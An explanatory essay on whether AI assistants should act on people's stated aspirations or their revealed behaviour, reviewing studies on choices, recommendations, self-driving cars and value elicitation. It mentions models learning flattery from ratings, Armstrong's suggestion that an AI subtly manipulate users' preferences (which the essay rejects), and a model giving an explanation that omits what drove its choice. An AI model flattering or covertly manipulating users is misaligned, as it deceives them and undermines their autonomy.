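The agent did three percentage points better with the choices than with the instructions, a difference of less than half a choice out of 13. But an agent that knew nothing about the person already got 65%, partly because some lotteries were plainly better than the alternative. The choices added nine points to that baseline, and the instructions added six.

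Two hard choices were enough to match the instructions, but two easy ones weren't, presumably because nearly everyone makes easy choices the same way. A shopping assistant would learn little from seeing the meat-eater pass over moldy bread, and more from seeing what she buys when the lentils are on sale next to the mince.

The instructions did worse mainly because people found it hard to put their preferences into words. When Claude wrote instructions from the same choices, an agent using them did about as well as one given the choices directly. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the participants'. Longer instructions don't guarantee a better result, though. Those written by another model, GPT-5.4, worked no better than the participants' own.

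Some preferences are also harder to describe than others. A woman might take a sure $40 over an 80% chance of $60, yet prefer a 20% chance of $60 to a 25% chance of $40. Under standard economic theory, dividing both chances by four shouldn't change her mind. The two agents did about equally well for participants with no such reversals. Each additional reversal was associated with a drop of about 4 points for the agent using instructions and under 3 for the one using choices.

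None of this shows that people described themselves as better than they were. Choosing between lotteries gives them little opportunity to do so, and Ellis and Huang leave it to future research to study the wish to look good.

The experiment also couldn't have shown that people's ideals should take priority, because it scored agents on how well they predicted what people chose next. If a timid investor writes, "Take more risks than I would," an agent that does as she asks will predict her next choices badly and get a low score.

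Participants had to pick one of the two agents to act for them. When one was more accurate, only 56% picked it, which isn't reliably better than chance. Ellis and Huang also gave a single agent both the choices and the instructions. When these favored different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 followed them 49% of the time. Two assistants with the same statement about animals and the same three years of receipts could therefore buy different groceries without the woman knowing why.

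### Articles people would ideally read

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, had 898 people rate news articles on how much they actually wanted to read each one and how much they would ideally want to. The researchers used these ratings to train one model to predict actual preferences and another to predict ideal ones.

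In the main experiment, 6,488 new people reacted to 42 posts of news articles, and a system then recommended one of ten other articles. Some people got the article that one model predicted they would actually most want to read, some got the article that another model predicted they would ideally most want to read, and some got one at random. For example, the ideal-preference model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the actual-preference model was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal.

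The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models picked different articles. Ratings are on a seven-point scale.

| | Actual-preference article | Ideal-preference article |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their best interest at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
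| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

Everyone had to read the recommended article, so the later ratings include people who hadn't chosen it. People also said they would pay about 19% more per month for the service that used their ideals.

A company would choose the actual-preference model if it counts clicks, and the other if it asks customers whether they feel better off. But the paper's title claims more than the experiment measured. People reported feeling better off after one article, and the experiment didn't test whether the finance tips improved their finances.

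This measure may also favor ideals. Someone who thinks she ought to read about pensions may also think she ought to say it did her good. Her rating is then another value statement, and it may reassure her about the kind of reader she is. The answers about enjoyment are harder to explain this way, since people admitted to enjoying the worthier articles less.

The "actual" preferences in this study were also self-reported. The researchers trained both models on ratings, so the study compared answers to two questions, and neither model learned from what people read in everyday life. That makes the result more useful for an assistant that can talk to its user. Such an assistant could ask two separate questions, as Tanner and Carlson did: how many meatless dinners the meat-eater would ideally like this week, and how many she expects to eat. If she answers "five" and "two", her answers reveal the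 gap before the assistant buys anything.

Asking people about their ideals doesn't settle which preferences a system should use when choosing for them, however. Sixty percent of the people offered an article that matched their ideal preferences chose to get a random one instead. In an ordinary app they could have ignored the article, and then it would have done them no good.

### Tweets people say they want

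Most large platforms infer what users want from their behavior. The ranking algorithm at Twitter (now X), for instance, used predictions of whether someone would reply to a tweet, share it or linger on it. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested how well the algorithm served 806 American users in February 2023.

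A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each user. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about each tweet, including whether the user wanted to see others like it.

The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the most recent ones, by about half a standard deviation. They also expressed more hostility toward the user's political opponents, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and left users feeling worse about those opponents, by about a sixth. Overall, users wanted the algorithm's tweets very slightly more, but they wanted its political tweets less than the political tweets among the most recent ones.

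Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spent more time on the site when it used the algorithm. By that measure, the algorithm did better than no algorithm. It did about as well at showing people tweets they say they want, and worse at showing them political tweets they say they want.

Milli and colleagues then ranked each user's twenty or so tweets by her answers and picked the ten she had said she wanted most. These tweets were happier and less angry, partisan and hostile than those chosen by Twitter's ranking.

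But most of the reduction came from dropping tweets by the user's opponents and tweets that attacked her own side. Tweets that attacked the other side were about as common as before. So stated preferences are not always high-minded, and many people apparently don't mind saying they want to see their opponents insulted.

Ranking by stated preference may work differently for other kinds of groups. Milli and colleagues cite research on Facebook by Amanda Agan and others, in which such ranking reduced how much people saw of their own race or religion. Milli's group suggests that favoring one's own party may be a considered preference and not only an impulse. Another possible explanation is signaling, since saying you dislike a political party is more respectable than saying you dislike a religion.

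Users could answer only "yes", "indifferent" or "no", so many tweets tied in the ranking. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favor of tweets less hostile toward political opponents, instead of at random, hostile tweets became much rarer, and users didn't see more tweets from their own side. The researchers chose that rule themselves rather than deriving it from users' answers, so it is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

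This was a simulation with very few tweets to choose from, and the algorithm had picked about half of them. The users were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. It isn't clear that any of these rankings change people for long. Milli and colleagues point to experiments on Facebook and Instagram, published the same year, in which changing the ranking had no significant effect on how people felt about their opponents up to three months later.

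Users weren't asked about their ideals. A user might want more tweets mocking the other party and also wish she didn't want them. Khambatta's question would have let her say so.

### Cars that sacrifice their passengers

Self-driving cars may have to follow moral standards that people set in advance. For "The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles" (2016), Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan surveyed about 1,900 Americans online. In one survey, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But people preferred to buy a car that would protect them and their families.

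People can consistently want everyone else to buy cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives while preferring a car that protects its passengers for themselves, even though this looks like hypocrisy. A protective car makes its owner safer but puts pedestrians at greater risk. Everyone might be safer if all cars minimized deaths.

Bonnefon and colleagues found little enthusiasm for a law that would bind everyone. Asked how likely they were to buy a self-driving car, from 0 to 100, people gave a median answer of 59 without such a law and 21 with one. They seem to have approved of a standard that they didn't want applied to their own car, even if it applied to everyone's. The researchers worried that the law might therefore lead to more deaths by keeping people in human-driven cars, which are more dangerous.

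No machine acted on these answers, and respondents gave nothing up by answering. The surveys compare what people say about morality with what they say about buying a self-sacrificing car. We don't know how either compares with what they would do when buying a car.

Later research suggests that people's answers depend on how researchers ask. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2018) collected almost 40 million decisions through a website called the Moral Machine, where visitors chose whom a car with failed brakes should hit. Visitors tended to spare larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old, although the strength of these preferences varied between countries. But the site made people choose between two outcomes. When Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2020) added the option of treating people equally, most participants chose it for characteristics such as age. A carmaker relying on the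 website might have concluded that the public wants cars to favor the young, when many people would rather cars ignored age.

People may also hold machines to a lower standard than themselves. Tripat Gill found in 2020 that participants thought it more acceptable for a self-driving car to harm a pedestrian to protect its passenger than to do so themselves while driving an ordinary car. They placed some of the responsibility on the car. If this is common, people could approve of worse behavior from a machine than from themselves.

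### Behaving differently for a machine that is learning

People may change their behavior if they know a machine is being trained on it. This is a problem for an engineer who trains a machine only on behavior because they distrust what people say.

*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) tested this with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split $10, and the other either accepts the offer or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. In the first experiment, 213 participants each responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6. About half knew their responses would train an AI they would face in a later session.

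Participants who were training the AI rejected more unfair offers ($3 or less) than other participants did, but treated fair offers the same way. They may have been doing this just to get better offers themselves later, so in a second experiment some participants trained an AI that only other people would encounter. These participants also gave up money to make the AI fair.

Participants didn't give up much. The bonus was 5% of what a participant had earned in one randomly chosen round, so turning down $2 cost her 10 cents if that round was chosen, and less than half a cent on average. Turning down the money was therefore a little like voting in a large election. The experiments don't show that people would hold out for a fair AI if doing so cost them a day's pay.

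Some participants may also have been reacting to feeling observed, whatever they wanted the AI to learn. While they were training it, the screen showed a picture of a webcam to remind them that they were doing so.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five more experiments. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. People again trained the AI to make fair offers whether or not they stood to benefit. The researchers then invited participants to play again and told them no AI would learn from their responses this time. Those who had trained an AI still behaved as though they were training one.

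Treiman and colleagues conclude that the new behavior had become a habit. If so, an engineer can't recover people's ordinary choices just by switching off the training. But a desire to be consistent, as in the foot-in-the-door studies, could produce the same result. Someone who has just spent a session insisting on fair offers may not want to accept $2 the next time.

In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), participants trained an AI that would *respond* to offers, including in some cases their own. A calculating player would accept unfair offers, both to keep the money and to teach the AI to accept her own stingy offers later. Across three experiments, people rejected unfair offers. Treiman and colleagues take this as a sign that participants relied on intuition, but participants may also have thought it through and decided that they didn't want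 to create a machine that accepts unfair offers.

The researchers see such changes as a source of bias in training data. They are right if the machine is meant to predict what people do when no machine is learning from them. If it is meant to propose fair splits, the altered choices may be better training data than the ordinary ones, because people were using them to show how they thought the machine should behave, which made the choices a kind of value statement. Similarly, if the meat-eater knows that her assistant learns from her receipts, she may buy lentils to influence it, and her receipts will no longer show only what she wants for dinner.

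### What people say they want from AI

Researchers can also ask people directly how an AI should behave. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analyzed answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries to an earlier survey, PRISM, which asked them to describe in two to five sentences how an AI should behave. The most common request was for truthfulness, which 49% of respondents mentioned. No other value appeared in as many as a quarter of the answers.

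Respondents who asked for a truthful AI didn't all mean the same thing. Some wanted facts with sources, some wanted the consensus of experts, and some wanted to hear every side. A few wanted unpopular views that they thought political correctness was suppressing. An AI that always deferred to experts would satisfy some of these people and annoy others.

They also disagreed about whether an AI should seem human. Of those who mentioned this, 57% were in favor and 33% against, and the rest had mixed feelings. One respondent knew that AI has no feelings but thought "a false compassion would go a long way". Many people attached conditions to their requests, for example that the AI should never sound human unless someone asks it to.

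Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale think these answers reveal a weakness in how developers train most language models. People pick the better of two responses, and developers combine the results into a single score, which doesn't show whether someone picked a response because it cited sources or because it was blunt. They also argue that models still make things up because current training methods fail to identify what people want. That is less convincing, since a developer can know that users want accuracy and still be unable to provide it.

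The survey answers are also value statements, and half of the respondents finished all of the roughly 20 questions within 13 minutes. People give up nothing by asking for the truth, and asking for it sounds better than asking for flattery. To learn how much people want the truth, researchers would need to see whether those who ask for it also prefer an accurate answer that contradicts them to an agreeable one.

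About 18% of respondents said they didn't want an AI to influence them, because they wanted to make their own decisions or worried about bias. That could be a problem for recommendations based on ideals. Readers in Khambatta's study trusted the service more when it used their ideals, but it offered them only one article. People may feel differently about an assistant that steers them all day, even toward goals they set themselves.

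### When a language model states principles

Language models also produce statements of value, and their choices don't always match them. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models general questions about principles and then gave them specific cases. The share of answers that followed a given principle differed between the general questions and the specific cases by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

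In one example, GPT-4.1 said that people choosing a partner put looks ahead of money. Playing a man called Peter, it chose the better-looking partner, but playing a woman called Kate, it chose the richer one. When Gu and colleagues asked why, its answer was about compatibility and didn't mention that Kate was a woman.

Some gaps in this study are not inconsistencies. In another example, GPT-4.1 approved of sacrificing one person to save five but wouldn't have a car swerve into two people to save five. Gu and colleagues counted that as a departure from its principle, though a person could hold both views if she thinks killing is justified only when it saves many more lives. The study also used only 23 general questions. A third model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave neutral answers to so many of them that the researchers left it out of the comparison.

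Neutral answers matter a great deal. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) ranked 16 values for each of 24 models, once from the model's answers about pairs of values and once from its choices in moral dilemmas. It measured how well the two rankings matched, with 1 meaning the same order and 0 meaning no relationship.

The match for Llama 3.1 405B, a large model, was about 0.2 when it had to pick a side every time. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "depends" or "equal" to the general questions, because this removed comparisons where it had no clear preference. When models could also give these answers in the dilemmas, the match fell to around zero or below for many of them, because they made too few definite choices to produce a reliable ranking. Whether a model appears to act on its stated values can therefore depend on which answers the researchers allow.

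Mahajan and colleagues gave each model its own stated ranking of principles as a standing instruction before the dilemmas. A few models then matched their rankings slightly better, but many did worse, including all the Claude models they tested.

Language models may state better values than they act on because they inherited the habit from people, but other explanations are possible. Gu and colleagues expected to find such gaps because models learn from text written by inconsistent people. Developers also train models to give acceptable answers to general questions about values, and that training might not carry over to an unfamiliar dilemma. A model could also be sensitive to wording. Each of these would produce a gap even if the model had no reputation or self-image to protect.

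To show that models inherit the gap from people, researchers could train similar models on text with different amounts of human talk about values and see whether the gap changes. They could also check whether models fall short of their principles in the same situations as people do, such as when being fair would mean giving something up and nobody is watching. Neither paper ran either test.

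## Should an AI serve aspirational statements or correct for them?

When the meat-eater says "I want to eat less meat", her shopping assistant still has to decide what to buy for dinner. People who work on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in line with human intentions or values, disagree about how the assistant should treat her statement. The assistant could discount it, since she may have said it to please her friends or herself. It could act on the statement, since it describes the person she hopes to become, or weigh it against everything else she wants. Some writers think neither what she says nor what she eats is a reliable guide to what she wants, and others think the assistant shouldn't be looking for her real wish at all.

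### Discounting for the audience

Doctors who ask patients how much they drink often assume the patients drink a little more than they say. An assistant could treat value statements the same way, by considering how likely a user would be to make the statement if she meant it, and how likely if she didn't.

Suppose that before she speaks there is a 40% chance that she sincerely aims to eat less meat. Among vegan friends, she would say so with probability 0.9 if she had the aim and 0.6 if she didn't, because her friends would like to hear it. Once she has said it, the chance that she is sincere is

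(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.5

So her remark raises the assistant's estimate that she is sincere only from 40% to 50%. Suppose instead that she tells nobody but commits herself to a plan, such as by paying in advance for three months of vegetarian dinners. If she would do that with probability 0.5 when sincere and 0.05 when not, the estimate rises from 40% to 87%. The same calculation works for other occasions.

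| What she does | Probability if sincere | Probability if not | Chance she is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says it among vegan friends | 0.9 | 0.6 | 50% |
| Keeps quiet among vegan friends | 0.1 | 0.4 | 14% |
| Says it at a cattle farmers' dinner | 0.3 | 0.02 | 91% |
| Makes a private binding plan | 0.5 | 0.05 | 87% |
| Makes no such plan | 0.5 | 0.95 | 26% |

The probabilities are invented, but they show how much the occasion matters. Saying it to cattle farmers is even better evidence than making a plan, because hardly anyone would say it to them to be liked. Failing to make a plan counts against her only mildly, since half of the sincere people in the example don't make one either. An assistant should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. If it heard her say this ten times among vegan friends and treated each remark as independent, it would reach 97%, even though a single wish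 to fit in could explain all ten.

The calculation also depends on the definition of "sincerely aims". It could mean that she will eat less meat next month, or that she would take a pill to get rid of her taste for it. Perhaps 10% of women like her have the aim in the first sense and 60% in the second. If the other probabilities stay the same, her remark to her vegan friends makes her 14% likely to be sincere by the first definition and 69% likely by the second. Researchers can improve either estimate by watching what people do, but they can't choose a definition that way.

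Stuart Armstrong makes this point about regret in a post titled *Normative assumptions*. Someone receives either a sword or a phone at random, and says she is happy if she gets the sword and unhappy if she gets the phone. If we assume that people express regret accurately, she preferred the sword. But we still can't conclude that she is rational, because she might be trying to hide her preference and be bad at lying. If she also keeps trying to get the sword, the theory that she is a bad liar becomes more complicated than the theory that she is rational, which gives us a reason to reject it.

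However, nobody trusts every expression of regret. Someone who opens a present in front of the aunt who chose it will probably say she likes it, whether or not she does. The assistant therefore needs a description of when to believe people, and a long enough description is as complicated as the odd theories it was supposed to rule out. Armstrong concludes that assumptions about when to believe people are part of the definition of what a person wants, rather than a means of discovering it.

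Labeling some statements as lies doesn't solve this problem, because the labels are human statements too and would need labels of their own. Armstrong's other post, *Normative assumptions*, suggests that developers first choose the emotions and personal stories they think matter and train the AI to recognize them. The AI would then question people and use these categories to interpret their answers. Armstrong admits that this still relies on human answers, but he expects it to go wrong less badly than letting the AI invent its own categories.

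The same post gives a reason to doubt the audience correction itself, because what a person wants may depend on who she is with. The meat-eater may really want to eat less meat when she is with her vegan friends and really want the roast when she is with her grandmother. In that case, neither audience is distorting an aim that she has everywhere else. The table is based on the assumption that company isn't a good reason to want something different. But the time of day seems like a good reason, and nobody calls a man inconsistent for preferring cereal at breakfast and curry at lunch.

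Someone who favors correction can reply that the assistant has to assume something, and that believing every statement is a worse assumption because it gives a polite remark to an aunt as much credit as a diary entry. Developers can also define "sincere" for a limited purpose. If the assistant only needs to know whether she will eat the lentils or throw them away, "sincere" can mean that she eats them, which can be checked against what she throws away. That definition is good enough for buying groceries, but it would be a poor way to decide how much she values animals.

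### Serving what people aspire to

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, take nearly the opposite view. They want developers to align AI with the values people aspire to, because the preferences people reveal through their behavior are often worse. Their main example is flattery. People say they want an AI to be accurate and honest, but they tend to reward agreement when they rate its answers, so a model trained on their ratings learns to agree with them. Hiring raters doesn't solve this, because those who lack expertise often mistake fluency and confidence for quality.

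One proposal is a "floor" that no user or culture can lower. Under it, the AI should be competent, which means solving the user's actual problem, while staying accurate, honest and lawful. Each standard has a test that doesn't depend on approval. Researchers can score an AI's forecasts, check whether its business plans produce businesses, and compare the confidence it expresses with its internal probabilities. Lawfulness here means supporting rules that apply predictably to everyone, so the AI shouldn't help with bribes even where they are normal. Above the floor, it should adapt to people's differences, such as how much they rely on their families.

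This is of limited help to the meat-eater because the floor describes what people want AI to be like, and she is talking about what she wants to be like herself. Kazeev and Phan leave diet to the user and say that the user's goal determines what counts as a competent answer. An assistant that respected their floor would tell her truthfully how often she had eaten meat, but it would still have to work out whether her goal was the one she stated or the one reflected in her purchases.

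A bigger difficulty is that Kazeev and Phan also reject values that people state openly. They cite estimates that about 30% of adults worldwide, and a majority in some countries, think a child's upbringing requires physical punishment. By their count, well over two billion adults live in countries where surveys find that most people reject homosexuality. They don't want AI to serve either view. But a father who says that children need the belt may be describing the strict parent he hopes to become rather than giving in to a bad impulse. If the AI shouldn't help him, someone has to choose which aspirations it should serve, and they can't choose just by asking people what they aspire to.

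Facts can sometimes settle the question. If the father wants his children to thrive, evidence that hitting harms them is a reason for a competent AI to advise against hitting them. It is harder to think of a fact that would refute someone who wants her family to marry only within its caste. Lawfulness can even favor the views that Kazeev and Phan want to exclude. Sex between people of the same sex is a crime in 67 countries, according to a 2023 count they cite, and a state could enforce such a ban predictably against everyone. They reasonably say that supporting the rule of law doesn't mean obeying every statute, but their four standards don't identify which statutes are unjust.

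Some of the evidence describes practices rather than values. In Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt, roughly nine in ten people said that getting a job through personal connections was common, but many of them may hate the practice. Better evidence of values is that fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe at work was never justifiable.

One good reply from Kazeev and Phan is that their standards are needed for almost any goal, so people with opposing goals have reason to accept them. Even the father with the belt wants accurate train times. This is more convincing for accuracy and competence than for honesty, since a salesman may do better if his assistant lies to customers. Kazeev and Phan partly concede this. They would let the AI write his sales pitch, because they think users would abandon a stricter assistant, but they would not let it invent a testimonial.

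Their other reply is that training on preferences involves selection too. In practice, "human preferences" means the preferences of whichever raters a company paid, and the public can't easily see who they were or what they chose. Kazeev and Phan would publish the floor with its reasons and let communities, researchers and regulators challenge it. Their proposal still involves selecting aspirations, but it would make the selection easier to dispute.

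### Weighing one wish against another

In 2019 Armstrong proposed a method, with roughly five steps, for combining people's preferences. It treats their wishes about themselves as evidence but doesn't always follow them.

1. Collect "partial preferences", which are comparisons a person makes in her own mind between two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. Brief hypothetical questions can bring these out without putting her in an unusual state of mind.
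2. Estimate how strongly she holds each one, giving less weight to those about extreme or unfamiliar situations.
3. Group similar preferences and extend them to cases she hasn't considered.
4. Combine her meta-preferences, such as "I want to be more generous", and use the result to raise or lower the weights of her other preferences.
5. Add everything up to get a single score for each possible outcome.

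Here is a small version for the meat-eater. Suppose that out of seven dinners a week she eats meat at m of them, and the assistant chooses m to maximize

(weight on taste) × √m + (weight on animals) × √(7 − m)

Because of the square roots, each additional dinner of one kind matters less than the one before. If her taste for meat has a weight of 6 and her concern for animals a weight of 4, the best plan has five meat dinners. The table shows what happens when her statement "I want to be someone who cares about animals" changes the weights.

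| Strength of the meta-preference | Weight on taste | Weight on animals | Meat dinners |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Weak | 5.4 | 5 | 4 |
| Strong | 4.5 | 6 | 3 |

Even the strong version doesn't make her a vegetarian. Armstrong doesn't let meta-preferences dominate because people can hold them quite weakly. For example, a vague desire to live up to some formal standard of behavior shouldn't override a deep love for a particular person. The result reflects both her taste and her conscience, and he expects most conflicts between preferences to allow a similar compromise.

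He treats some wishes as "identity preferences", which are about the person herself. Wanting to understand black holes is different from wanting somebody to understand them, and a machine that explained them to everyone else would satisfy only the second wish. Such preferences seem more fragile than others, so he suggests it may be better not to simply add them up. Suppose the meat-eater wants to be both a kind person and a good granddaughter. A plan that scores 8 on one and 2 on the other has the same total as a plan that scores 5 on both. One of his suggestions, a rule that gives the most weight to the lowest score, would choose the second plan.

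The main objection is that people may be especially bad at saying how an AI should treat their preferences. The post *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* says that people often make claims about this that would be disastrous if an AI acted on them, so each additional level of preferences about preferences makes the result less trustworthy. Its author adds in the comments that people sometimes say foolish things about remote situations to protect their self-image. For example, someone might tell an AI "always put my principles first" because it sounds admirable, without having considered that her principles could conflict with her child's birthday dinner.

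A commenter on the post suggests that the AI list the reasonable interpretations of what someone has said, find cases where they lead to different actions, and ask about those. So it would ask the meat-eater about the birthday dinner before acting on her principle. This should work well for dinners, which she knows a lot about. The post's author doubts that it would work for decisions about humanity's distant future, where people's answers are likely to contradict each other.

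Armstrong's safeguard is that the total includes people's strong preferences against terrible outcomes. If extending her wishes for autonomy and against pain led to a plan that killed everyone, her preference for people not to die would count heavily against that plan. This protects against outcomes she would recognize as terrible, but less against a subtle mistake in the weights, which she might never notice.

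He also expects people to resist a machine that tells them what they truly want. He suggests that, if we were confident the result was fairly safe, we might want the AI to subtly manipulate a person's preferences toward it. One reader objected that people should be free to change the result, and would trust the AI less if they discovered the manipulation. The reader is right. Also, the weights are the AI's estimate of what the person wants, so if the AI changes her preferences to match the estimate, her later agreement no longer shows that the estimate was right.

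### When moral conviction is a bid for status

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI alignment for many years, thinks most people resemble those described in Will Storr's book *The Status Game*, who display their morality to gain standing in a group and come to see the group's rules as plain facts. In 2021 he argued that researchers often mistakenly imagine someone who suspects her moral beliefs are confused and would be glad to think them through, which may be true of moral philosophers.

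Storr cites a study in which only 31 of 11,672 American organ donations were anonymous. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since people often donate a kidney to a relative, which is hard to do anonymously. His historical examples are more worrying. Marie Stopes, whom *Guardian* readers voted Woman of the Millennium for her work on birth control, also wanted to stop people she considered unfit from having children. An AI that helped her live up to her ideals would have helped with both causes.

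Dai fears that an AI could understand people perfectly and still help them do terrible things. If someone asks it to make her more moral, and she partly means having fewer doubts, it might remove the doubts that would have stopped her from doing something terrible. He wrote that part of him was more afraid of many futures in which alignment succeeds than of one in which AI wipes out all life. Looking at people's conduct instead of their words wouldn't reassure him much, since people have also committed atrocities in the name of morality.

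One reader replied that nearly everyone's morality works this way, including that of philosophers, whose group just awards status for different things. Dai agreed and thought this was another reason to worry, because AI advisers could disrupt philosophers' competition for status too. The reader also argued that people's underlying values are largely genetic and include some concern for others, and that moral talk mainly determines which values people pretend to have. If so, an AI that looked past the talk would find something less frightening.

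That applies the audience correction to morality as a whole, and it too requires a definition of a person's true values. The reader proposed that they are the values that make her look most like a rational agent. Given Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, this definition would work only with further assumptions about how people think.

Another proposal from the discussion aims to protect people from one another's convictions. The AI would imagine everyone negotiating over the future in two rounds. In the first, it would consider only what people want for their own lives. The outcome would become the fallback for the second round, in which people could also bargain over each other's lives, but nobody would have to accept anything worse than the fallback. For example, someone could ask for her neighbor to be punished, but the neighbor could refuse.

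Dai pointed out that negotiation would give everyone's representative a reason to exaggerate how bad the alternatives were, since this could get them a better deal. If too many did so, the talks could fail. The reader agreed that this was unsatisfactory and suggested that the AI could learn from how people behaved before they had anything to gain by exaggerating. But as earlier sections showed, people overstate their values even in anonymous surveys, so the older data would contain some distortion too.

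In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Steven Byrnes (2025) proposes that people have an innate drive he calls Approval Reward. It makes us feel good when someone we are paying attention to is pleased with us, and eventually also when we only imagine that they would be. His proposal gives a reason not to treat the desire for approval as mere contamination.

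Byrnes contrasts people with a simple goal-seeking machine. The machine has no reason to object to its own goal, because keeping the goal helps the machine achieve it. A person, however, can want candy and wish she didn't. Byrnes thinks such wishes come mostly from imagined approval, because she would feel proud to be someone who could resist candy. On his account, the desires we call our own are roughly the ones that would impress our friends and heroes if they could read our minds.

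If Byrnes is right, an assistant can't find the meat-eater's real aim by ignoring every desire that depends on the approval of people she admires, because it might be left with only her taste for mince. It would also have to ignore motives that almost everyone wants people to have, such as pride in following the rules, which he thinks keeps most judges and police officers honest even when they could get away with taking bribes.

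However, his account also supports part of Dai's worry, because it implies that what people endorse depends on whom they admire. One of Byrnes's readers described replacing the people whose approval they imagined with a fictional character of their choosing. The reader reported feeling proud of selfish acts for almost the first time, and being barely affected by the deaths of loved ones. This is one person's account and can't be checked. But if an imagined audience has that much influence, an AI that someone talks to all day might become part of that audience and change the aspirations it was supposed to serve.

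Byrnes's theory relies on a circuit in the hypothalamus that he has sketched but nobody has established, and he accepts that approval isn't the only source of people's wishes about themselves. Whether or not that circuit exists, a person's wish to impress her friends gives an assistant reason to ask whether she would still choose those friends' standards, but it doesn't show that her aim is fake.

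### What a good assistant would do

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue against making anyone's preferences the target of alignment. People construct preferences from their values and circumstances, and both change. If the meat-eater's preferences change because she has learned something, the assistant can try to serve the better-informed ones. But if she moves in with a vegan or takes up cooking and comes to like different food, neither set of preferences is mistaken. An AI that serves only her current preferences may also have a reason to change them to ones that are easier to satisfy.

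One proposal is to align an AI with the standards that suit its role. People already judge human assistants this way. Without knowing everything a boss wants from life, we can tell that a secretary who reads the boss's private letters is bad at her job.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe several such standards for a general-purpose assistant. The assistant should admit that it is uncertain about what the person wants, and be careful about applying a preference from one situation to another. When her options are hard to compare, it should help her understand them and let her decide. It should respect her values, which can take priority over an immediate request, and let them change without manipulating her. It should also respect other people, which may mean talking her out of something she would do in anger, or refusing to help her hurt someone.

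A good shopping assistant can tell the meat-eater that the lentils cost less and that she threw away the last two bags, and offer to find a recipe, without settling whether she is really an animal lover. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single score for how well the assistant has done may be fine for limited tasks such as buying groceries, because people are usually willing to trade price against quality. A single score is less suitable when someone is buying groceries as part of an attempt to become a different person.

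They also think this describes current training better than "human preferences" does. Companies often ask raters whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, not whether they would personally enjoy it. The difference can change the result. If most users say they would like an AI that reproduces copyrighted stories, counting their votes would favor allowing it, while asking what is fair to everyone involved might give copyright holders a veto.

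Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to agree on the standards for an AI's role, and expect different standards for different AI systems. Kazeev and Phan object that if the people negotiating hold harmful values, the agreement may simply endorse those values. If Dai is right about morality, the problem is worse, since people could use the negotiations to show off their convictions.

I don't think this defeats the proposal, because agreeing on a role requires much less than agreeing on morality. A vegan and a butcher can both accept that a shopping assistant shouldn't lie about what is in stock. But "respect her values" brings back some of the original problem. Although the role guides how the assistant behaves while it is unsure, the assistant still has to decide what her values are when what she says she values doesn't match what she eats.

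Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman have tried to learn more about people's values than slogans or purchases reveal. In 2024 they tested a method called moral graph elicitation on 500 Americans. A chatbot asked participants how an AI should respond to difficult requests, such as one for advice about abortion, and what they would pay attention to when deciding. Participants then judged whether a person who moved from one value to another had become wiser. About 89% said the process represented them well.

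This approach suits aspirational statements because it treats a change of values as a possible improvement. It also replaces "I care about animals" with details, such as whether the speaker notices how an animal was kept or only whether it suffered when it died. But participants were still describing themselves to a listener, and feeling well represented doesn't show that they would act on what they said.

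In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and others call for "thick" models of value, which would distinguish lasting values from passing preferences and represent how a person's choices depend on the people and institutions around her. For example, a thick model might record that a person eats less meat when her canteen serves decent alternatives. The proposal is still mostly a research program. Someone will still have to decide which of her wishes are lasting values, though with more evidence than her purchases alone provide.

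### Planning the week's dinners

An assistant has to act before anyone resolves these disputes, and leaving the meat-eater's order unchanged is also a choice. It can start by asking her. Suppose she gains 3 from having some of the mince replaced with lentils if she sincerely wants to eat less meat, and loses 6 if she doesn't, while being asked annoys her enough to lose 1. If the assistant is 50% sure she is sincere, replacing the mince without asking loses 1.5 on average, while asking first gains 0.5 if she answers honestly. At 87%, replacing it without asking gains 1.8 and asking gains 1.6, so the assistant does better not to ask again.

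How the assistant asks affects whether she answers honestly. "Shall I swap two of this week's five meat dinners?" is easier to refuse than "Do you still care about animals?", which invites her to defend her self-image. The assistant should ask in private, and before the dinner, since Batson's participants adjusted their standards to suit what they had already done. It should also keep its questions short, because Armstrong warns that questioning people can create preferences they didn't have.

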